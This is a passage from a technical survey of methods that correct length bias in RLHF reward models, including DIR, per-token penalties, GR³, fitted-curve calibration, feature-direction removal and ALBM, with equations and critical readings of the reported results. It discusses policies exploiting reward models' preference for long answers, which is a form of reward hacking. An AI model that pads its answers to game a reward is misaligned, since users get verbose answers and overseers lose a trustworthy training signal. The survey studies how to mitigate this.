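The first part measures how well the classifier predicts a pair's own value of $b$. The second measures how well the same prediction fits the other pairs in a batch of $B$. When the two are equal, the features no longer help to identify the longer answer. Training alternates between the classifier and the reward model, so the classifier keeps learning to detect any length information that remains.

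DIR always subtracts the rejected answer from the chosen one, so if it fully succeeded, the score gap would have the same distribution whether the chosen answer was longer or shorter, and accuracy would be equal on the two kinds of pairs. A reward model that agreed with every label would meet this condition, so DIR, like the conditional version of the causal method, can in principle keep preferences for length. But it penalises a model for being more reliable on one kind of pair, even if those pairs are easier.

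In practice, the method removed only part of the dependence on length. On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.533 to 0.468. This was the lowest correlation among the methods compared, which included those of Shen and colleagues and of Bu and colleagues but not ODIN or the causal method. In a linear fit, length would still account for 22% of the variation in scores, down from 28%. Chosen answers were on average shorter than rejected ones in the training data, so the experiment does not show how much the method reduces accuracy when most chosen answers are longer.

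The policies improved more than the correlation suggests. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, a policy trained with DIR from Llama 3.1 8B won 54.3% of comparisons with the baseline, and its answers averaged 679 tokens compared with the baseline's 754. On AlpacaEval, it had the highest length-controlled win rate, at 19.7% compared with 13.2% for the next best method. It also had the highest raw win rate, at 31.3% compared with 29.4% for the next best. With a less thoroughly trained starting model, DIR had the highest length-controlled rate but the second-highest raw rate.

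Average accuracy over nine tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 62.8% to 66.2%. About three quarters of that gain came from one test, TriviaQA, where the baseline's score was unusually low. With the other starting model, the average gain was similar and spread more evenly across the tests. These results come from the team that developed the method.

### Setting the strength

The regularisation strength $\lambda$ has no standard value that carries over between methods. ODIN's length loss stays between −1 and 2, but the causal penalty sums a term for every pair of bins, so going from 10 bins to 30 makes the same $\lambda$ almost ten times as strong. Wang and colleagues therefore searched values from 0.1 to 100. A developer has to train several reward models with a wide range of $\lambda$ values and compare them on the same held-out pairs.

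The DIR experiments show that the best correction strength depends on the test pairs. The team tried seven values of $\lambda$, the correction strength, from 0.1 to 10. On RewardBench, accuracy was highest at $\lambda=1$ and dropped sharply at 10, which they describe as "over-correction". On RM-Bench, the model with $\lambda=10$ had the higher total, 70.2% against 69.4%. RM-Bench varies the style of its answers so that the better answer is more elaborate in easy pairs and less elaborate in hard pairs. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on hard pairs from 47.9% to 64.4% and lowered it on easy pairs from 88.9% to 74.9%. A test set with more easy pairs would therefore favour the weaker correction.

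The re-rated sample is a better basis for choosing $\lambda$ than either benchmark. As $\lambda$ rises, a developer can count how many endorsed and how many unwanted preferences for longer answers the reward model loses. Increasing $\lambda$ makes sense while it mainly removes preferences for padding, as in the router pair, but should stop when the model's preference begins to flip on pairs like the one about bread. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows whether a difference between two settings is larger than chance would produce.

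ODIN also permits a milder correction without retraining the reward model, because the length head is still available. The policy could train on

$$r^Q + \kappa\, r^L, \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1,$$

where $\kappa=1$ restores the full reward and $\kappa=0$ is the setting Chen and colleagues use. In the example with the rater, the score depends on content alone when $\kappa = 2a/(2a+b)$, which is the share of length's apparent value that comes from useful content. This is 1 for the rater who cares only about content, 0.5 for the one with $a=0.15$ and $b=0.3$, and 0 for the one who cares only about length. Re-rating gives a rough idea of that share, though a single value of $\kappa$ cannot suit every prompt.

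An overcorrected reward model gives clearly lower scores to longer answers to the same prompt, and ranks the shortest answers first even when the prompt asks for detail. Its accuracy keeps falling on pairs where people chose the longer answer, but barely rises on pairs where they chose the shorter one. If removing a useful sentence from an answer raises its score, the length penalty outweighs the credit for content.

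## Subtracting length from the score

A developer who cannot retrain a biased reward model can still adjust its scores before using them to train the policy. The crudest way is to subtract a fixed amount for every token. Finer methods estimate from data how the score depends on length, then remove that dependence from either the score itself or the features used to compute it. One of these methods feeds the estimate back into training.

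### A fixed penalty per token

The simplest correction replaces the score $R$ with

$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,\ell(y),$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the answer's length and $\lambda$ the penalty per token. In the version that Singhal and colleagues added to PPO in 2023, the penalty grows and shrinks with the scores:

$$R' = R + \left(1-\frac{\ell(y)}{N}\right)s.$$

Here $s$ is a moving average of the standard deviation of scores in a training batch, and $N$ is a length the policy should not exceed. Each token lowers the score by $s/N$. A very short answer gains almost one standard deviation, an answer of length $N$ gains nothing, and a longer answer loses points.

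Training with this penalty failed to converge on WebGPT and Stack, meaning that the reward did not rise, but it converged on RLCD. There, answers averaged 72 tokens, compared with 59 before training and 94 after standard PPO, and they won 44% of comparisons with the standard policy's answers. The starting model had won only 37%, so the penalised policy had probably improved, but by less than the standard policy. The judges may have preferred longer answers, which could explain part of the gap.

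Singhal and colleagues see the failures as further evidence that PPO relied on length. This explanation fits WebGPT, where only 2% of the usual rise in score came from better answers of the same length, more closely than Stack, where about half the rise did not depend on length. Variants such as a penalty that starts only beyond a threshold failed in similar ways, and stricter variants generally made convergence harder.

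Rescaling the scores without using length worked better on WebGPT. The team subtracted a running mean from the scores and divided by a running standard deviation. Answers then averaged 128 tokens instead of 230 and won 49% of comparisons with standard PPO. On Stack and RLCD, the same rescaling won only 46% and 41%. A length correction can therefore shorten answers partly by changing the scale of the scores.

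DPO has no separate score to subtract from, so the penalty has to go into the loss, and Park and colleagues introduced a length term of this kind in 2024. The form of such a term follows from the KL-regularised objective. If every token costs $\alpha$, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(R-\alpha\ell)/\beta}$. Solving for $R$ and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss

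$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}+\alpha\big(\ell(y^{+})-\ell(y^{-})\big)\right).$$

The length term acts as a penalty despite its plus sign, because it makes the policy learn less from pairs that length already explains. If $\alpha=0.01$ and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the length term alone predicts the choice with 73% probability before training, when the two log-ratios are zero. The pair then pushes the policy with a strength of 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the strength is 0.73. The small bias-only model of Shen and colleagues has the same effect, but here a straight line with a preset slope replaces it.

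Fixed penalties shorten answers, but their effect on quality is less predictable. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections for various biases and found that five, including those of Singhal and Park, reduced quality in at least one reported setting. In their own GRPO runs, a fixed penalty shortened answers but also made the policy overconfident.

### Why one coefficient cannot suit every prompt

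A single $\lambda$ would be enough if the reward model added the same amount per hundred words on every prompt and no user cared about length for its own sake. Subtracting that amount would then remove the credit for padding in the router answer but keep the credit for the extra causes in the bread answer.

Subtracting a fixed penalty for each word can discourage words the user wants, such as those that make a note for guests friendly. A reward model's scores may also rise steeply with length among short answers and hardly at all among long ones, so a penalty set for the short answers overcorrects the long ones. And the penalty for fifty extra words is the same whether they double an answer or lengthen it by 5%.

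A small length penalty decides the ranking when the answers to a prompt have nearly equal scores, but changes little when the scores differ widely.

Li and colleagues show that ignoring such differences can reduce accuracy, although they tested a fixed limit rather than a per-token penalty. They trained a model on mathematics, with rewards based on checking the final answer, and compared ordinary GRPO with a version that cut responses off at about 4,000 tokens. On MATH500, the limit reduced the average response from 5,788 tokens to 1,438 and accuracy only from 87.2% to 86.5%. On the harder competition problems of AIME24, accuracy fell from 41.0% to 32.5%. The hard problems needed longer responses than the easy ones, and a biased scorer cannot explain the loss because no learned reward model was involved.

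### Scaling the penalty to the group

Li and colleagues propose a penalty called Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR³, which compares each answer with the others the policy wrote for the same prompt. Instead of subtracting, it multiplies:

$$R'(x,y_i) = R(x,y_i)\cdot S_i,\qquad S_i=\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average length in the group. With $\alpha=0.5$, an answer of average length keeps 67% of its reward, one half as long keeps 80%, and one twice as long keeps 50%. A prompt that draws long answers gets a generous allowance automatically.

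Multiplying the reward by a length factor, rather than subtracting a length penalty, matters most when a short, bad answer is compared with a long, good one. Suppose a wrong answer (reward 0) has a quarter of the average length, and a right answer (reward 1) has twice the average. Subtracting $0.6\,\ell/\bar\ell$ leaves the wrong answer with −0.15 and the right one with −0.2, so the policy learns to give short, wrong answers. Under GR³, which multiplies, with $\alpha=0.5$, the wrong answer still gets 0 and the right one gets 0.5. Li and colleagues trained with additive penalties of several strengths, and each time answers quickly became shorter and task reward declined.

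GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward before updating, which makes the difference explicit. With $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ for the group means, the two methods leave

$$\begin{aligned}\text{additive } (R+\lambda S):&\quad (R-\mu_R)+\lambda(S-\mu_S),\\ \text{multiplicative } (RS):&\quad \mu_S(R-\mu_R)+R(S-\mu_S)-\operatorname{Cov}(R,S).\end{aligned}$$

The additive method weights length by the same $\lambda$ for every answer. The multiplicative method weights it by the answer's reward, so a poor answer gains little from being short.

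This protection is narrower than it appears, because the push towards brevity vanishes only when all the rewards are exactly zero. If every answer in a group has the same positive reward, the shaped rewards differ only in $S$, and the common reward cancels when GRPO divides by their standard deviation. A group of equally mediocre answers therefore produces as strong a push towards brevity as a group of equally excellent ones.

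Multiplying also makes the ranking depend on where the scores' zero point is. Li and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1 in their analysis, but learned scores can be negative, and multiplying a negative score by a smaller factor raises it, which favours long answers. Adding a constant to all scores can also change the ranking. With $\alpha=0.1$, an answer of average length that scores 1.0 is rescaled to 0.91, and one twice as long that scores 1.2 is rescaled to 1.00, so the longer one ranks higher. If 5 is added to both scores before rescaling, the results are 5.45 and 5.17, and the shorter one ranks higher. Preference data do not determine that constant, so a developer has to fix the range of the scores before choosing $\alpha$.

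The method also has a rule for choosing the penalty's strength, meant to avoid discouraging representative high-quality answers because of their length. In the test with a learned reward model, Qwen3-8B gained as much reward with GR³ as with plain GRPO while writing much shorter answers, so the extra length under plain GRPO was evidently not needed for those gains. GR³ let the answers grow moderately at first and limited their length later in training. However, the penalty does not measure the reward model's length bias, so it favours the shorter of two equally scored answers even when the reward model already undervalues long ones.

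### Fitting a curve to score and length

Another approach is to estimate the relation between score and length from the reward model's own scores. A calibration that Huang and colleagues published in 2025 does this without retraining. It needs a collection of scored answers but no human labels, and in outline it computes

$$R'(x,y)=R(x,y)-\hat f\big(\ell(y)\big).$$

The curve $\hat f$ comes from local regression. Its value at 300 words is found by fitting a straight line to the scores of answers with lengths near 300, giving the nearest ones the most weight, and taking the line's value at 300. Repeating this across the range of lengths produces a curve that can follow changes in how scores vary with length. A robust version gives less weight to answers with unusual scores.

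Zhao and colleagues put a fitted curve into training in a method they call FiMi-RM. They first train an ordinary reward model and let it acquire its length bias. A small network then learns to predict the scores from length alone. It turns the number of tokens into 32 features and outputs $\hat r(\ell)$, and its training maximises the size of the correlation between $\hat r$ and the actual scores. In the last stage, the reward model trains on

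$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ranking}}+\big|\rho(R,\hat r)\big|,$$

so it has to predict the human choices while its scores lose their correlation with the curve. Because the bias changes as the reward model learns, the two networks take turns, eight steps each.

The function of length that correlates best with the score is the average score at each length, $\mathbb{E}[R\mid\ell]$. If the small network learns this function and the penalty still falls to zero, the average score must be the same at every length. ODIN's length loss rules out only a linear relation, so the score could still rise and then fall with length. FiMi-RM would remove that pattern, but the spread of scores could still vary with length, which the strictest form of the causal method would prevent.

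Zhao and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogues. The fitted curves of score against length rose almost linearly for short answers, flattened for longer ones, and in some cases dipped slightly at the end. A constant penalty per token would therefore be too weak for short answers or too strong for long ones.

The corrected models lost accuracy on pairs where the longer answer was chosen, gained accuracy where the shorter one was chosen, and were slightly less accurate overall. The longer answer was chosen in 58% of pairs, so offsetting each point lost on those pairs required a gain of about 1.4 points on the rest. The paper still reports better length-controlled win rates and less verbose answers, both when the models picked the best of eight answers and when they relabelled 8,000 pairs for DPO.

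### What the curve absorbs

A curve fitted to scores and lengths contains everything that changes with length, including quality. For a reward model that credits $a$ per useful point and $b$ per hundred words, the average score at length $\ell$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid\ell]=a\,\mathbb{E}[c\mid\ell]+b\ell.$$

Subtracting the average score for answers of the same length leaves $a(c-\mathbb{E}[c\mid\ell])$. Like ODIN's quality head, this score rewards an answer only for having more useful points than average for its length.

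In this invented example, the reward model has no length bias. It adds 0.3 to the score for each useful point and nothing for length. Longer answers contain more useful points until there are none left to add.

| Length in words | Useful points on average | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 400 | 3 | 0.9 |

After the correction, a typical answer scores zero at any length, so the 200-word answer with three useful points only ties with the 50-word answer with one. A 200-word answer with two useful points scores −0.3 and ranks below the 50-word answer, even though it is more useful.

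The curve in this example rises and then flattens, like the ones Zhao and colleagues found. Hu and colleagues found a similar shape in GPT-4's judgements and attributed it mainly to the information in longer answers. The shape of a fitted curve is therefore no evidence that it represents bias, and fitting the curve more closely does not separate useful content from padding.

A developer can isolate the effect of length on the score by comparing answers with the same content, such as concise and wordy versions of one solution.

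### Removing a direction from the features

Fein and colleagues use such versions to find length inside the reward model. Before it produces a score, the network represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, the vector $h$. The team averages $h$ over wordy correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averages it over concise correct solutions to the same problems, and takes the difference. Scaled to length one, this difference is a direction $p$ along which wordy and concise solutions differ. The correction removes the part of $h$ that lies along it:

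$$h' = h-\alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p,$$

with $\alpha=1$ for complete removal.

This too is a subtraction from the score. If the last layer computes $R=w^{\top}h$ plus a constant, the new score is

$$R'=R-\alpha\,(p^{\top}h)(w^{\top}p).$$

The factor $p^{\top}h$ measures the answer's wordiness as the model represents it, and $w^{\top}p$ is how much the model's score rises with wordiness. The correction lowers the scores of wordy answers when $w^{\top}p$ is positive, meaning the model rewards wordiness, and raises them when it is negative, meaning the model penalises wordiness, so nobody needs to know the direction of the bias beforehand.

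The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one, before and after removal.

| Reward model | Concise solution | Wordy solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

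For the four newer models, accuracy on concise solutions hardly changed, and three of them became clearly more accurate on wordy correct ones. The fourth, Skywork-Llama-8B, improved by two points, which is not statistically significant. DeBERTa lost its high accuracy on wordy solutions because that accuracy had come from scoring longer solutions higher.

On the broader RewardBench2, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the correction does not significantly degrade the models, but their test only had to rule out a loss of more than five points. AllenAI-Llama-8B, which gained the most on wordy mathematics, lost 1.9 points on RewardBench2.

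One direction may not hold all the information about length. The team trained a linear classifier to tell wordy solutions from concise ones by their features, removed the direction it used, and trained another. They measured each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random wordy solution above a random concise one, where 0.5 is guessing. This probability fell from 0.996 to 0.509 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but only from 1.000 to 0.770 for the small Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, so a good deal of information about length remained in the smaller model's features.

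The direction also depends on the rewriting that produced it. The wordy solutions also contain more explanation, and if a reward model represents length and explanation in much the same way, removing one removes the other. That does little harm when correctness is the main concern, but could do more when the user asked for an explanation.

### Two corrections under best-of-n

Two overlapping teams, Lamparth et al. and Fein et al., both report a 2026 re-test of the calibration and of feature removal under best-of-64 selection. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models chose among them with and without each correction. On AlpacaEval, the researchers fitted both corrections on 293 prompts and tested them on 512 others.

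The direction removed on AlpacaEval was a new one, computed from the difference between the two longest and the two shortest of the 64 answers to each prompt. These answers differ in content as well as length, so the direction can also capture differences in quality, as a fitted curve can.

In the table, the first three columns of figures are correlations between reward and length among answers to the same prompt. The last two are length-controlled win rates against the answers the uncorrected model chose, so a rate below 50% means worse choices.

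| Reward model | Uncorrected | Calibrated | Direction removed | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

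The calibration nearly eliminated the pooled correlation, but afterwards the four newer models favoured shorter answers to the same prompt. AllenAI-Llama-8B had already favoured them slightly before the calibration. Quality improved a little for two models, declined for two, and stayed the same for Skywork-Llama-8B.

Feature removal brought the same-prompt correlation closer to zero for every model and improved the choices of four. But a correlation closer to zero did not always mean better answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation shrank from −0.061 to −0.011, yet its win rate was only 46.2%, the worst result in the table. Perhaps the removed direction carried useful information, or the model's mild preference for shorter answers had improved its choices.

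The team repeated the test on GSM8K, where they could check the answers. They fitted the corrections on 512 questions and tested them on 807 others.

| Reward model | Correlation: uncorrected, calibrated, direction removed | Accuracy of the chosen answer: uncorrected, calibrated, direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.297, 0.015, −0.005 | 32.8%, 32.3%, 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.030, 0.146, 0.001 | 71.5%, 67.9%, 71.3% |
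| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.022, 0.112, −0.007 | 68.3%, 68.3%, 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005, 0.134, −0.008 | 71.9%, 71.3%, 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024, 0.074, −0.013 | 65.8%, 66.2%, 65.7% |

Here the calibration pushed the four newer models towards longer answers instead, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell by 3.6 points. Feature removal raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of that gain came from DeBERTa. The newer models had almost no same-prompt correlation to remove, and their accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points.

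The calibration probably erred in opposite directions on AlpacaEval and GSM8K because it fits one curve across all prompts. Suppose the score rises by $b_{\text{within}}$ per hundred words among answers to the same prompt, and the pooled curve has slope $b_{\text{pooled}}$. Subtracting the curve leaves a slope of $b_{\text{within}}-b_{\text{pooled}}$. On AlpacaEval, prompts that draw long answers may also draw high scores, which would make the pooled curve too steep and the remaining slope negative, so the corrected score would penalise long answers. On GSM8K, hard questions would tend to draw long answers with low scores. The pooled curve would then slope downwards, and subtracting it would reward length.

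A developer could avoid this error by subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the curve. The fit would then compare only answers to the same prompt, but the curve would still include any quality that rises with length among those answers.

The old DeBERTa model had the strongest length bias and benefited most from feature removal. Newer models with small same-prompt correlations can improve by only a point or two, and the wrong correction can lose more than that. Measuring the same-prompt correlation and the accuracy on concise and wordy solutions beforehand will show whether there is a length bias to correct, and in which direction.

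## Making the weight on length depend on the prompt

Most of the corrections so far treat length the same way on every prompt, whether the user wants a tutorial or a yes-or-no answer. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that this is why corrected reward models agree less well with human choices. Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), learns from each prompt how much length should count. Other researchers state the desired length in the request, so nobody has to infer it from raters' choices.

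### The cost of uniform correction on WebGPT

Bu and colleagues trained four reward models from the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna on WebGPT: an ordinary model, one trained on length-balanced data, one that used ODIN and one that used ALBM. A failure in the table means the model scored the rejected answer higher.

| | Accuracy, all pairs | Failures, longer-chosen pairs | Failures, shorter-chosen pairs | Reward–length correlation |
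|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19% | 64% | 0.51 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44% | 37% | −0.11 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45% | 39% | −0.07 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30% | 47% | −0.02 |

The ordinary model's figures imply that the chosen response was the longer one in about 59% of the test pairs. To keep overall accuracy the same, a method must therefore gain about 1.4 points on the other pairs for each point it loses on these. Balancing lost 25 points and gained 27, but needed to gain about 36. ODIN lost 26 and gained 25, but needed about 37. ALBM lost 11 and gained 18, slightly more than the 16 it needed.

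In the same figures, the ordinary model preferred the longer answer in about 74% of pairs, the balanced model and ODIN in 48%, and ALBM in 60%, which is almost exactly the human rate. Yet ALBM has the correlation closest to zero, which is possible because the correlation is apparently pooled over prompts.

ALBM's one-point lead over the ordinary model is too small to rely on. The paper does not give the size of the test set, but if it was a tenth of WebGPT's 19,600 examples, the lead has a standard error of at least 0.8 points. The failure rates also do not quite match the reported totals. With the longer answer chosen in 59% of pairs, they imply an accuracy of 62.9% for ALBM. Its leads of four and five points over the two uniform corrections are more convincing.

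*Patterning in Practice* (2026), a later study, supports the claim that uniform correction loses accuracy. It reduces bias in reward models by reweighting the training data, and for comparison it includes a version whose weights depend only on how much longer the chosen answer is. The length-only version raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs, but it lost far more accuracy than the full method on the easy pairs and on preferences from outside the training distribution. Its weights had the same overall scale as the full method's, without separate tuning, so a weaker correction might have done better.

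### A head that reads the prompt

ALBM starts from ODIN's two heads, a quality head $r^Q$ and a length head $r^L$ on the same network. It adds a third head that reads only the prompt and returns a weight $w(x)$. The policy trains on

$$R(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + w(x)\,r^L(x,y).$$

Where ODIN discards the length head after training, ALBM keeps it and lets the prompt decide how much it counts.

Four losses train the model. The main one is the usual ranking loss on the combined score:

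$$\mathcal{L}^{R} = -\log\sigma\Big(\big[r^Q(x,y^{+})+w(x)\,r^L(x,y^{+})\big]-\big[r^Q(x,y^{-})+w(x)\,r^L(x,y^{-})\big]\Big).$$

The published formula closes the bracket of $\sigma$ after the chosen answer's score, leaving the rejected answer's score outside. This must be a misprint, because the Bradley–Terry model applies $\sigma$ to the difference between the two scores.

Another loss makes each head predict the human choice by itself:

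$$\mathcal{L}^{DR} = -\log\sigma\big(r^Q(x,y^{+})-r^Q(x,y^{-})\big)-\log\sigma\big(r^L(x,y^{+})-r^L(x,y^{-})\big).$$

ODIN has no such term, so its quality head can penalise length by any amount as long as the length head compensates. Here, a quality head that penalises length too much will mispredict pairs in which the longer response was chosen, which increases its own loss. The length head also receives conflicting training signals, because pairs in which the shorter response was chosen push it away from simply counting tokens.

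The remaining two have the same form as ODIN's length loss, here written $\mathcal{L}^{EL}$, and its orthogonality loss, here $\mathcal{L}^{IL}$. The total is

$$\mathcal{L}^{R}+\lambda_{DR}\mathcal{L}^{DR}+\lambda_{EL}\mathcal{L}^{EL}+\lambda_{IL}\mathcal{L}^{IL}.$$

The extra heads add only 0.75% to the time of a forward pass. Choosing the three strengths takes more effort, and the paper does not give the values used.

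### What the prompt head learns from choices

Only the ranking loss trains the prompt head. For a single pair, the loss pushes $w(x)$ in the direction of

$$(1-P)\,\big(r^L(x,y^{+})-r^L(x,y^{-})\big),$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gives to the human choice. If the chosen answer has the higher length score, the weight rises, and if it has the lower one, the weight falls. Over many pairs, the head learns how strongly raters leaned towards the longer answer on prompts of a similar kind. It gets no information about why they did.

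Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a hundred extra words bring two useful points on average and that each point is worth $a=0.3$ to raters, but that the direct weight on length, $b$, now differs between kinds of prompt. If we ignore the loss on the separate heads, the quality head can learn $0.3(c-2\ell)$, with $\ell$ in hundreds of words, and the length head can learn $\ell$. The prompt head then fits the raters' choices best with $w = 0.6+b$.

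| Kind of prompt | Raters' direct weight on length ($b$) | Learned weight ($w$) | Effect of 100 words of padding on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asked for a brief answer | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Length left open, content easy to check | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| User asked for an expansive style | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| Content hard to check, raters trust length | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.3 |

A developer would want the results in the first three rows, and a uniform correction could not produce all of them. In the fourth row, the method has learned a bias that raters show only on certain topics. It cannot distinguish this case from the third, because raters make the same choices in both. Legal work may belong in the fourth row, because the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study made their comparisons so quickly.

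In this idealised case, the combined score is exactly the one raters use to choose, including their bias. ALBM may therefore remove only the exaggeration that an ordinary reward model adds to the raters' preference for length. The WebGPT figures fit this, since the ordinary model preferred the longer answer far more often than people did, while ALBM preferred it about as often as people did. The method cannot detect whether raters themselves give length too much credit.

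### What "length-sensitive" means

The paper bases its argument on two types of query. Users want longer answers to "length-sensitive" queries and direct answers to "length-neutral" ones. Bu and colleagues say that the harm from uniform corrections occurs on length-sensitive queries, where length has a legitimate role. Their WebGPT results appear to confirm this, because failures on length-sensitive data more than doubled with either balancing or ODIN.

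But the experiments sort queries by the lengths of the two answers, not by what users wanted. The appendix defines a pair as length-neutral if the chosen answer is shorter than the rejected one, and length-sensitive otherwise, so these are the same as the shorter-chosen and longer-chosen pairs. The appendix states only that the length-sensitive pairs "may reflect a preference for longer content", which is a more careful claim than the rest of the paper makes.

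Under this definition, the bread pair and the router pair are both length-sensitive, because the rater picked the longer answer in each. A reward model that prefers the short router answer counts as failing on length-sensitive data, even though a length correction should produce that preference. A prompt that appears in several pairs can also belong to both types. If raters chose at random, about half of their pairs would be length-sensitive.

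Other work has since adopted the label. Lamparth and colleagues cite the result as a rise in failures on length-sensitive prompts "where annotators favor the longer response". The rise was measured on individual pairs of responses, so it does not show that annotators consistently prefer longer responses to any given prompt.

The paper's example of a length-sensitive query is also open to dispute. It says that people who write "Explain to me like I'm five" typically want longer, more detailed answers. But the phrase is a request for simple language, and many people who use it would be satisfied with three plain sentences. The paper's example of a length-neutral query is a question about what makes garlic and other non-pepper foods spicy. Someone who asks this might well want a paragraph on the chemistry.

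The evidence supports only the narrower claim that balancing and ODIN made the model disagree with raters on many more of the pairs where the raters had chosen the longer answer, and that ALBM avoided over half of that increase. To learn how many of those disagreements were mistakes, Bu and colleagues would have needed new judgements of the pairs. Dividing the pairs by prompt would have required raters to state the right length before seeing any answer.

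### The policies and the judge

Bu and colleagues normalised the reward models' scores so that differences in scale would not distort the comparison, then trained policies against each model with PPO. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model. The table shows the percentages of wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

| Reward model | Average length | All prompts | Length-sensitive | Length-neutral |
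|---|---|---|---|---|
| No PPO (starting model) | 198 | 16 to 50 | 12 to 52 | 20 to 48 |
| Ordinary | 261 | – | – | – |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25 to 45 | 20 to 56 | 30 to 34 |
| ODIN | 206 | 28 to 31 | 26 to 40 | 30 to 22 |
| ALBM | 228 | 37 to 28 | 40 to 30 | 34 to 26 |

Only ALBM's policy won more often than it lost, and it did so in both groups. The paper does not give the number of prompts, but every figure for the two groups is a multiple of two per cent, which suggests fifty prompts in each. With a hundred prompts in all, ALBM's nine-point lead would have a standard error of about eight points, so it could easily be chance. The balanced policy's losses on length-sensitive prompts are too large to be easily explained by chance.

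GPT-4o may itself favour long answers, which could explain why the three corrected policies rank the same by win rate as by length. But length cannot explain all the results, because ALBM's answers beat the ordinary policy's while being 13% shorter, and ODIN's policy did much better than the starting model with answers only slightly longer. A comparison at matched lengths, like the one Chen and colleagues ran for ODIN, would have been more informative.

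### Following human ratings by topic

To check that ALBM adapts to the prompt, Bu and colleagues turned to SHP, a dataset of Reddit posts and replies. They took four of its categories, which cover academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. For each, they changed the lengths of the two answers in opposite directions and computed

$$\text{Length Effect} = \big|A_{\text{chosen lengthened, rejected shortened}} - A_{\text{chosen shortened, rejected lengthened}}\big|.$$

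If a model is right on 90% of pairs when the chosen answer is the lengthened one and on 50% when it is the shortened one, the effect is 0.4. A model that ignores length has an effect of zero. Because the effect is an absolute value, a model that strongly favours short answers would also have a large effect.

The ordinary reward model had a high Length Effect in every category, and ODIN had a lower one. ALBM's Length Effect varied between categories and followed the correlation between human ratings and length more closely. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the weight responds to the prompt.

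This comparison is still weak evidence that the weight on length is right. A gap in accuracy and a correlation are measured on different scales, so the comparison can only show that they rise and fall together, which can happen by chance with four categories. The human preferences in the comparison are also the same kind of data that trained the model. If readers of legal advice upvote long replies because they look expert, a reward model that has learned the same bias will match the human trend.

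### Other datasets and base models

To address doubts about a single experiment, the paper reports further tests, two on other datasets and two with other base models. The table gives accuracy, then the correlation between reward and length.

| | Ordinary | Balanced data | ODIN | ALBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogues | 63.4%, 0.66 | 63.3%, 0.32 | 63.1%, 0.23 | 65.1%, 0.32 |
| Stack | 60.7%, 0.36 | 54.2%, −0.05 | 54.4%, 0.10 | 59.1%, 0.20 |
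| Llama 3 8B | 64.5%, 0.44 | 61.0%, 0.12 | 60.2%, −0.13 | 63.3%, 0.26 |
| Vicuna 13B | 63.3%, 0.27 | 57.6%, −0.04 | 58.7%, 0.23 | 62.9%, 0.22 |

ALBM was the most accurate correction in all four tests, but it beat the ordinary model only on Anthropic's dialogues. It was less accurate than the ordinary model on Stack and with both other base models, so the gain in accuracy on WebGPT is not typical. Overall, ALBM loses less accuracy than balancing or ODIN.

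Two of these results don't fit well with the idea that uniform suppression causes the drop in accuracy. On Anthropic's dialogues, balancing and ODIN cut the correlation with length by half or more and lost almost no accuracy. With Vicuna 13B, ODIN barely changed the correlation but lost over four points of accuracy, while ALBM, at nearly the same correlation, lost less than half a point. Something other than the removal of length must have hurt ODIN there, perhaps its added loss terms or their settings.

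The experiments also don't show that making the weight depend on the prompt improves accuracy. Unlike ODIN, ALBM adds the length score back to the reward and makes each head predict the choices, and either change could explain its better accuracy. The experiments lack a control in which ALBM uses one constant weight for all prompts. Such a model would be close to the partial correction $r^Q+\kappa\,r^L$ that an ODIN model already allows.

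Bu and colleagues list their small number of datasets as a limitation. In preliminary experiments, they found length exploitation with only some models and datasets, and they ran their tests in settings where it occurred. They do not establish which combinations of data, method and model are most prone to it.

### Limits written into the request

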